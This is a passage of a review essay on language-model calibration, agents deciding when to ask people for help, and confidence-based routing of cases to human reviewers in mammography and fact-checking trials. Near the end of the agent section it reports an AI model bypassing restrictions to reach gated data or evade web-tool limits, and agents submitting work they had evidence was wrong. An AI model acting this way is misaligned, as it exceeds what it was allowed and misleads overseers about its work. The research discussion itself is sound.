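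*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state one confidence for its reasoning and another for its answer. It adds two penalties to the RLCR reward: the squared gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and the squared confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. With these penalties, the model earns the most reward by stating less confidence in its answer than the true probability that it is right. If both penalties had a weight of one, a model with a 50% chance of being right would earn the most by stating 40% confidence in its answer.

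Compared with RLCR, the method reduced calibration error for all three models tested. The effect on discrimination depended on the model. After training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.83 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.69 elsewhere. The older Qwen2.5-7B gained only 0.02 on mathematics and nothing elsewhere.

### Work without a single checkable answer

Except in Leng and colleagues' methods, these rewards require a person or program to mark each answer right or wrong, and the marks can be wrong even for short answers. Terven and colleagues reviewed 62 responses that their exact-match program had marked wrong and judged 40 of them right. They did not choose the sample to estimate the overall error rate, but a confidence reward based on such marks teaches a model to doubt right answers that are worded differently from the answer key.

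*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to questions with several acceptable answers. The model lists a few candidates, each with its own confidence, and the reward scores each candidate. On a set of medical cases, a list of three contained more correct diagnoses than three separate samples, but the first diagnosis listed was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer from ordinary RLCR. Computing the reward still requires a list of accepted diagnoses.

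A legal memo or a research plan has no answer key, and it may be sound in one part and wrong in another. A developer could have a second model grade the work, but the first model would then learn to predict the grader's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. Methods that need no answer key have a similar limit, because they teach the model to estimate how likely people are to like an answer.

### How much of the damage is reversible

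Developers can reverse most of the calibration damage on the kind of question they train on, and often about half of it on other questions. There is less evidence on ranking. RLCR and the method of Lee and Lee start from models that have not been through preference training, so they show how to avoid the damage rather than how to repair it. Xiao and colleagues repaired calibration in preference-trained models but did not measure ranking.

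Terven and colleagues' selector is the best sign that the ranking can recover. It used the same post-trained model with a small add-on and ranked that model's answers much better than P(True) did, so the model probably still had some information about which answers were wrong that the usual score didn't reflect. Nearly all of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer and questions with short answers. An operator of a larger model would have to test the ranking again on the work that reviewers will see.

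## Agents that must decide when to stop and ask

An agent that works through many steps may become uncertain long after the user has stopped watching. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, give the example of a request to count "quick pit stops" in a database. Neither the request nor the database defines "quick", and the agent can discover this only by looking. If it picks 25 seconds without asking, every later result depends on that choice, and the user receives a finished table that looks just like a correct one.

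Asking also interrupts the person's other work, and they may need to find out what the agent has been doing. As with deferral, a question is worth asking only if the expected reduction in errors outweighs this disruption.

Handing over the whole task is a different choice, because it also saves the work that remains. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule for a weaker model that can pass a task to a stronger one. With *p* for the weaker model's chance of success, *q* for the helper's, *c* for the cost of handing over, *w* for the cost of an error and *r* for the cost of finishing the work, handing over now is cheaper than finishing when

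*p* < *q* − *c*/*w* + *r*/*w*.

This is the earlier deferral rule with *r*/*w* added. Suppose the helper succeeds 95% of the time, and an error costs ten times as much as handing over and twenty times as much as the whole task. The threshold then falls from 90% at the start of the task to 85% at the end. The agent can also take one more step and decide then, with more evidence. Shaikh proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the best policy with this option is still a threshold that changes from step to step.

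### Tasks with planted gaps

Trinh and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, built HiL-Bench from 300 tasks, half software changes and half database questions. They chose tasks that leading models could mostly solve, then planted three to five gaps in each. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing values, 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern Californian schools that names southern ones.

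The agent can call a tool named ask_human, in which another language model stands in for a colleague. The tool returns the missing information if a question targets one of the gaps, and otherwise returns only "irrelevant question". The researchers kept only tasks that reference models without the tool passed at most 5% of the time, so guessing rarely works.

Most gaps appear only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the task description and the ask_human tool.

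The benchmark's measure of asking, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of questions that target a gap) with recall (the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, only four of which are relevant. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that resolves the same four gaps with five questions scores 80%. An agent that asks one relevant question and guesses at the other four gaps has perfect precision but scores only 33%.

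In the table, success means that at least one of three attempts passed.

| Model and task | Success with full information | Success when it must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
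| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Trinh and colleagues report that, across both kinds of task, models succeeded on 75–89% of tasks with full information and 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one question per database task, although each had about four gaps. Gemini averaged 6.6 questions, but nearly two-thirds of them were irrelevant.

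Success is much lower than recall because a task normally passes only if the agent resolves every gap. If an agent resolves each of four gaps 60% of the time, independently, it resolves all four in only 13% of attempts. Even at 90% per gap, it resolves all four in 66% of attempts.

Some of the drop comes from the tool. In a validation test, it recognised 91% of relevant questions. At that rate, four good questions would all get answers only about 69% of the time, though an agent can rephrase a question and try again. Every task contains gaps, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would bother a person when nothing is missing.

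In *From Questions to Decisions*, Zhou (2026) recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people answered agents working on planning tasks such as driver scheduling. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, the people left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of cases, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. An agent may therefore have to ask again even when its first question was good.

Training can improve how models ask. In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B on 120 database tasks and, in a separate run, 120 software tasks. The model gained 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. On 30 held-out tasks of each kind, Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points for database tasks and 17 for software tasks. Success rates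 rose too, and training on one kind of task gave smaller gains on the other.

This reward favours frequent questions. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end, so asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of being relevant. An operator whose staff are busy would want the agent to ask only when that chance is higher.

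### Newer models and commercial coding agents

Newer models do much better on the same benchmark. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.0. These scores appear to be the percentage of tasks passed when the model must decide whether to ask. They aren't exactly comparable with the original results, since Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38.3 instead of 24, but that difference is too small to explain the whole improvement. Success rates also don't show how many unnecessary questions the models asked.

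A model's behaviour also depends on the software that runs it, which supplies its tools and standing instructions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. With their default settings, the agents rarely used their built-in tools for asking questions. Some of the software discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had moved from planning to writing code.

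The researchers then added a separate ask_human tool and instructions on when to use it. The best set-up raised Codex's success rate from 7% to 53%, but Claude Code's only from 3% to 15%. Telling Codex that it "MUST ask" or it would fail raised its questions from 0.5 to 4.7 per run. Claude Code improved more when it was forbidden to infer answers from existing code. A blanket instruction to ask suits a benchmark in which every task has gaps, but in ordinary work it could cause many needless interruptions.

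Agents also need to know which missing facts matter. In Zhou's 43 planning tasks, some hidden facts changed the best plan, while others were worded similarly but made no difference. Four frontier models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. Their first plans were unworkable on 58–98% of tasks when facts were missing, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start.

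### Predicting success before, during and after the work

An agent that doesn't ask could still help reviewers if its confidence were lower on the tasks it failed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 software tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. One copy of a model did the work, and another, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success at several stages. The table gives the average prediction, with the AUROC in brackets.

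| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
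| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |

In the standard post-task review, 72% of the predictions on failed tasks gave a 70% or higher chance of success. A rule that sent people only work scored below 70% would have missed those failures. The differences in AUROC between stages are uncertain because there were so few tasks, but none of the scores reliably ranked successful work above failed work.

Seeing the finished code sometimes made the model's estimate of success less accurate. On a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the model gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the required setting names might be hard to find. It raised this to 82% after reading a plausible-looking solution, but the solution failed.

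Confidence usually fell during the work, but it fell about as much on successes as on failures. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve. An operator who stopped agents when their confidence dropped would therefore have interrupted much of the successful work. In a small test by Shaikh, however, an estimator trained on earlier attempts got better at separating success from failure as a model wrote code. The poor results midway may therefore come partly from asking the model for its confidence instead of training a separate estimator.

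Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs lowered its overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell almost equally on successful work (11 points) and failed work (12 points), so the prompt barely helped separate the two. Platt scaling, which adjusts estimates without changing their order, worked much better when applied to the ordinary estimates, giving an expected calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. For the other two models, the prompt may have helped distinguish failures from successes. Confidence fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes for Gemini, and by 16 and 8 for Claude, but neither difference was statistically significant. The bug-hunting review also cost more than twice as much.

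Agreement among the models was no more reliable. Before attempting the tasks, all three predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of them, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which covers 24 months of model development, found that agents' calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but their ability to tell the tasks they would solve from those they would fail had improved on some tests and worsened on others.

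### How sure a model must be before it acts

Two models with the same confidence can behave differently if one requires more certainty before acting. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured this for eight models on four kinds of decision: whether a hotel guest will cancel, whether a lender will approve a loan, whether readers will find a comment toxic, and which of two films a person will prefer. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. The prompt included a simple statistical rule for the case and stated how often that rule was right.

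DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied this accuracy to estimate the level at which each model would escalate half the time. They call this level the model's implicit threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

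Under Chow's rule, a threshold of 53% is right if an error costs about twice as much as a review, and one of 92% if it costs about twelve times as much. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its decisions even if it were certain to be right. These prompts didn't state costs, so an operator who switched models could change the reviewers' workload severalfold without meaning to. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

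The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's inferred confidence averaged 80%, close to its accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxic-comment condition. Models' confidence was also largely unrelated to their escalation thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average confidence, 97%, but was among the models most likely to escalate.

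Operators can change a model's threshold for escalating more easily than they can change its confidence. When an error counted four times as much as an escalation, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62.0% of cases. Telling the model this ratio raised the figure only to 63.9%, and letting it reason at length left the figure at 61.9%, but doing both raised it to 78.8%. For GPT-5-mini, doing both raised the figure from 64.7% to 87.1%.

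Fine-tuning helped more. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost of an error and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice in all or nearly all cases, including the film choices, which were not in its training data. When the prompt didn't give the accuracy, the model was right about 84% of the time. It made up an accuracy, usually 75–85%, and used it correctly in the calculation. When an error cost far more than escalating, the made-up number rarely changed the decision, but when an error cost only four times as much, the model chose correctly just 48–68% of the time.

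### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex goals, it asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to the software vendor Cosmic. Claude Code also asked more than twice as often on these goals as on the simplest ones.

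This suggests that the agent has some sense of which tasks are difficult, but the counts don't show whether it asked at the right moments. Anthropic notes that the agent may ask unnecessary questions and that product features such as a planning mode may prompt some of them. Many stops also had little to do with doubt about what the user wanted. Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and a timely question might have prevented some of these interruptions.

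People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users therefore rely less on checking each action and more on noticing when something has gone wrong, which is hard if the agent has made a wrong assumption without mentioning it.

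### Noticing a problem and acting on it

An agent may fail to ask because it doesn't notice that anything is missing, or because it notices and carries on. Trinh and colleagues found both failures in HiL-Bench. In one case, GPT-5.4 had documentation stating that a database column did not exist, but used the column anyway to define "stable economic conditions". Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that a task was impossible and then submitted an answer.

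The second kind of failure also occurred in the other models. Claude reportedly detected that it was stuck in 45% of one category of failures, but this figure comes from 20 database attempts without the ask_human tool. For all four models with the tool, 29–40% of such failures involved submitting work despite evidence that it was wrong, though these samples were also small.

Some failures to stop involve no subtle uncertainty. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, or used link shorteners to get past limits on its web tool. The cases had minimal real-world impact, and Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. A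 restriction is a clear place to stop and ask, so better calibration alone would probably not have prevented these actions.

Failures to act look easier to fix than failures of detection, at least in these experiments. Instructions alone greatly increased how often Codex asked, and fine-tuning taught a small model to apply a cost threshold almost perfectly. But that model still couldn't judge its own accuracy, the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested could barely tell their successes from their failures, and the agents in Zhou's study found important facts only slightly more often than unimportant ones.

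Operators can require approval for some actions whatever the agent's confidence, so that oversight of those actions doesn't rely on detection. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible, so requiring approval for irreversible calls would mean about eight reviews per thousand calls, if the software could recognise them. This rule wouldn't catch the 25-second definition of a quick pit stop, because a query with a wrong number looks as harmless as any other.

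## Clinical trials of score-based allocation of human reading

Breast screening is the largest field test of using a model's score to decide how much human attention a case gets. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), although they find cancer in only about one woman in 200. Radiologists are in short supply, so researchers have looked for mammograms that need only one reader or none.

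### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a commercial AI system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the system also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists still decided whether to recall each woman for further tests.

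Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported on the first 80,033 women. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. They found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, and recalled 1.5% of women unnecessarily in each group. The table shows where the cancers were in the AI group.

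| Risk score | Women | Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 |

The 7% of women with a score of 10 had 85% of the cancers found. An earlier meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite suggests that a second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or about 18 among 40,000. If those 18 were spread across the scores the same way, second readings of the 2,875 highest-scoring mammograms would find about 15 of them.

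These counts include only cancers found by radiologists, who examined the high-scoring screening exams most closely. The better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. In earlier studies of the same software, only 45% of interval cancers had scored 10 at the previous screening, so the rule could have left many of these cancers with a single reader.

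Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in the Lancet in 2026 (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The detection rates in the table come from a 2025 analysis of the same women.

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
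| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, as it was designed to do. It didn't establish a reduction, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the trial's analyses measured breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Overdiagnosis is a concern because, in the interim analysis, screening with AI had found 60 cancers confined to the milk ducts or lobules, compared with 38 without AI, and some cancers of this type never progress.

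MASAI changed several things at once. Removing second readers doesn't find more cancers, so the extra detections probably came from the marks and from radiologists knowing the score. Lång and colleagues intended the score to influence radiologists, expecting them to recall fewer healthy women when it was low and miss fewer cancers when it was high. No group in the trial had second readings assigned at random or by a score hidden from the radiologists, so the trial shows that the whole procedure worked but not how much the allocation contributed.

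Other trials changed the number of readers without using a score to choose the cases. In ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective study, AI replaced one of the two radiologists on every mammogram. One radiologist with AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone detected 0.98 times as many, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

### Risk of disease and chance of error

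MASAI's score estimates the risk of cancer, not the chance that the AI is wrong, and the two can rank cases very differently. Suppose a model decides alone whether to recall each woman, its probabilities are exact, and missing a cancer is 30 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. The model should recall anyone whose probability of cancer is above 1 in 31, or about 3%. The table gives the expected loss from the better of its two choices, counting one unnecessary recall as 1.

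| Probability of cancer | Better choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Don't recall | 0.03 |
| 3% | Don't recall | 0.90 |
| 90% | Recall | 0.10 |

A rule that gives extra readers to high-risk cases would start with the third woman, but the model would recall her anyway. A reader could do much more good on the second case, where the model rates its two options almost equally.

MASAI's policy still makes sense because radiologists made the decisions. The second reader was there to catch cancers that the first had missed, and a cancer can be missed only if the woman has one, so it was reasonable to assign second readers where cancer was most likely. The trial is evidence that a risk score can direct a second human reading, but it doesn't support the first premise of the argument for targeted review, that a model's confidence is lower on its own errors.

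RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study in which Verboom and colleagues used an AI system that separately estimated the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the cancer probability for the most suspicious area, which is highest when that probability is 50%. The AI decided the cases where it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest.

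Cancer was about equally common among the certain cases (9.8 per 1,000) and the uncertain ones (8.6 per 1,000). In MASAI, by contrast, radiologists found 72 cancers per 1,000 among women with a score of 10 and one per 1,000 among the others. The Dutch uncertainty score was little help in predicting who had cancer, but it identified cases on which the AI was less reliable. The AI's AUROC for ranking cancers above normal mammograms was 0.96 on the certain cases and 0.87 on the uncertain ones.

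Verboom and colleagues set the rule's thresholds on half of 41,469 past examinations and tested it on the other half. The AI would have decided 38% of cases alone, with almost no change in recalls or in cancers found (6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists). It would have made about a fifth of the recalls without any radiologist seeing the mammogram.

### Letting the model decide the cases it is sure of

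In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) had earlier tested a similar policy with a single score. Their model gave each mammogram a malignancy score between 0 and 1. It classed mammograms scoring below a lower threshold as normal and those scoring above an upper threshold as suspicious, and a radiologist decided the cases in between. The policy thus treats both very low and very high scores as confident predictions.

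The researchers set the thresholds on data from six German screening sites and tested them on 82,851 mammograms from two others. They compared the results with one radiologist's original decision, made before any discussion with colleagues. The model alone was less accurate than the radiologist, but the two together were more accurate than either alone, and the model correctly cleared 63% of the normal mammograms without a radiologist. One threshold setting cleared 73.8% with about the same sensitivity as the radiologist. Another cleared only 44.5% and raised sensitivity by 6.1 percentage points, but it also produced more false alarms.

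*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system developed at Google that uses a diagnostic model's score to decide whether to rely on the model or defer to a clinician. CoDoC learns from past cases, using the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the result of later tests for each one. It estimates how well the model and the clinicians do at each score, and defers to the clinicians where they do better. A setting determines how much missed disease counts relative to false alarms. This simple form of learning to defer works with a finished commercial model because the only thing it needs from the model is its score.

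With few past cases, many different thresholds can fit the data equally well, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Leibig and colleagues had instead searched directly for the best thresholds. CoDoC gave nearly the same results as that method when the set of past cases was large, and better results when it was small.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women. The table compares it with the test at the two new German sites. "Radiologists alone" means one reader in the German study and two readers in the British study, with a third to settle disagreements.

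| Who decides | Germany: sensitivity | Germany: specificity | Britain: sensitivity | Britain: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Model and radiologists | 89.8% | 94.3% | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The British sensitivities are lower mainly because that study counted every cancer found within 39 months, including those that both readers had missed. The German study left those out, so it can't show whether the model would have cleared the women who had them. In Britain, CoDoC would have cut the average number of readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The specificities in the table imply about a fifth fewer false positives, although the paper's abstract gives 25%.

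Dvijotham and colleagues also applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in Bangladesh. It reduced false positives for three of them but brought no significant gain for the two most accurate. The researchers then allowed the rule up to ten separate score ranges and trained it on the test cases themselves, which gives an upper limit on what any rule based on the score could achieve. Even this rule brought almost no gain for those two systems. An operator can run the same check on past cases before hiring reviewers.

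The German, Dutch and British results come from retrospective simulations that combined recorded human decisions with new model outputs. No radiologist worked under the rule. Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification by the model. Radiologists who knew that the model had already removed the easy cases might also read the rest differently, just as MASAI's designers expected the risk score to change how radiologists read.

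Germany's screening programme has since used AI in routine work. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, among 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, at similar recall rates. The study did not randomise the women, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026) tested the reverse rule, in which the AI makes the decision if the radiologist is uncertain. Four radiologists with two to five years' experience read past cases at hospitals in Iran. In a variant that took the more severe of the two verdicts, sensitivity rose from 54.8% to 83.9% and specificity from 83.6% to 91.1%. The researchers excluded cases that experts rated "probably benign", which are among the cases where a reader is most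 likely to be unsure.

### Why screening is a favourable case

Screening involves the same decision for every mammogram, whether the woman needs further tests, so developers can set a threshold on thousands of similar cases. A general-purpose language model, by contrast, may answer a legal question, then write code, then summarise a meeting. The thresholds that Shen set on school science questions failed even on a different set of multiple-choice questions.

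Biopsies, cancer registers and later screening rounds eventually reveal most screening errors. Because interval cancers are so rare, MASAI still needed more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up to rule out a 20% rise in them. Many errors in a language model's memos or research plans are never discovered, so an operator may have no comparable way to check what the threshold let through.

MASAI used one type of X-ray machine and one version of the AI software, yet the software gave only 7% of women a score of 10. Its developers had meant each score to go to about 10% of mammograms. Larger changes do more damage, as when Dvijotham and colleagues moved the model in the British test to a new group of American women. The model became less accurate, and they used local cases with known outcomes to adjust CoDoC. Companies replace language models every few months, and each replacement can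 change what a given confidence score means.

MASAI's readers were also specialists. Twelve of the 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 examinations a year, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. An operator can measure such a reader's accuracy on each kind of case, but often can't do this for people who review a language model's work, because their tasks are too varied.

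Some language-model work resembles screening, such as sorting large numbers of similar insurance claims whose outcomes later become known. The trials are a better guide to that work than to the work of a general assistant.

### A language model checking clinicians

In the closest recent trial of a language model with practising clinicians, the model checked the clinicians' work. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a tool called AI Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes in the background at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The tool pointed out possible mistakes, and the clinicians kept the final decision. The trial therefore tested whether a model can direct a person's attention, but not whether its confidence can be used to select which of its own answers need review.

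*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study of 39,849 visits, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. A later trial randomly assigned 103 clinicians and enrolled 9,691 patients, according to ReachMD. The tool improved decisions and notes, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. With so few failures, a trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit or harm.

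## How accurate people are on the cases a model hands over

The cases a model is least sure about are often hard for people too, so reviewers who do well on ordinary work may do much worse on the cases the model defers to them. The fourth premise requires that they still do better than the model on those cases.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) found that three small models were all less confident in educational scoring decisions when human raters had disagreed. Claude Haiku's average confidence was 91% when the raters were unanimous and 83% when they split. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), GPT-5.2 made errors on 3.8% of the 79 cases that human annotators were sure about and 28.6% of the 21 they were unsure about. Some of those extra errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which also came from human judgments.

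Reviewers of deferred cases also work under unusual conditions. They see one hard case after another, may know that the model deferred each case, and may see its answer before giving their own.

### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing by confidence on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate, and trained fact-checkers supplied the correct answers. The model, a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. Its final verdict and confidence score came from self-consistency over 50 runs per sentence. Separately, 475 people recruited online rated the sentences without help, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average.

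People made the decisions on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Who decides | All 1,918 sentences | 280 deferred | Other 1,638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92.4% |
| Majority of human raters | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82.2% |
| People on deferred sentences, model on the rest | 89.3% | 71.3% | 92.4% |

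People were 11 points less accurate on the deferred sentences than on the rest, while the model was 32 points less accurate. People therefore made about 30 fewer errors than the model on the 280 deferred sentences, which accounts for the whole gain of 1.6 points.

The deferred set contained about 111 of the model's 236 errors, so perfect reviewers would have raised overall accuracy to 93.5%. The actual raters achieved about a quarter of that improvement. They gave about 1,500 ratings, at 5.5 per sentence, or about 50 for each error removed.

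Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which may slightly overstate the gain. A later round of human ratings, with the same threshold and sentences, again showed a gain. An appendix gives the majority vote's accuracy as 84.7% instead of 80.6%.

### Ten ways to present a deferred case

To test whether the model's work could still help people on sentences it had deferred, Jain and colleagues divided a new round of raters into ten groups. One group had no assistance, and the other nine saw different parts of the model's output, such as its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts or confidence. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.

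| What raters saw | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong | All deferred sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts followed them whether they were right or wrong. The model was wrong on two in five of the deferred sentences, so the harm from following its wrong verdicts cancelled most of the benefit from following its right ones. Quotations gave raters something to check without suggesting a conclusion. The quotations may also have been sound in many cases where the model drew the wrong conclusion from them.

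Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference. A debate format, in which raters saw one case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", also made almost no difference, although it avoided over-reliance. The debate gave raters twice as much to read as any other format, so they may have ignored much of it.

Raters still relied on wrong model output even though the interface warned them in several places that it could mislead them. In a separate test, the researchers doubled the hourly pay of raters who were at least 80% accurate, but raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts relied on wrong ones as much as before.

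The evidence of over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. Only one of the nine forms of assistance significantly improved overall accuracy, with a p-value of 0.023. Even if none of them had any effect, at least one of nine independent comparisons would produce a p-value that low about a fifth of the time.

In a follow-up, 264 people saw the search results and quotations, and several of them rated each sentence. The majority rating was right on 84.5% of the deferred sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But many of them may have done the task before, because the researchers had invited everyone from the earlier rounds.

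A third round suggests that practice explained much of the improvement. Unassisted raters were now right on 74.1% of the deferred sentences, up from 67.3%. Routing by confidence reached 90.3% with their majority vote and 90.5% when raters also saw the quotations, so the quotations no longer made a clear difference. Showing raters everything, including verdicts and confidence, reduced their individual accuracy on the deferred sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. As raters improve, following a model that is right only 60.5% of the time lowers their accuracy more.

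### A wider range of tasks

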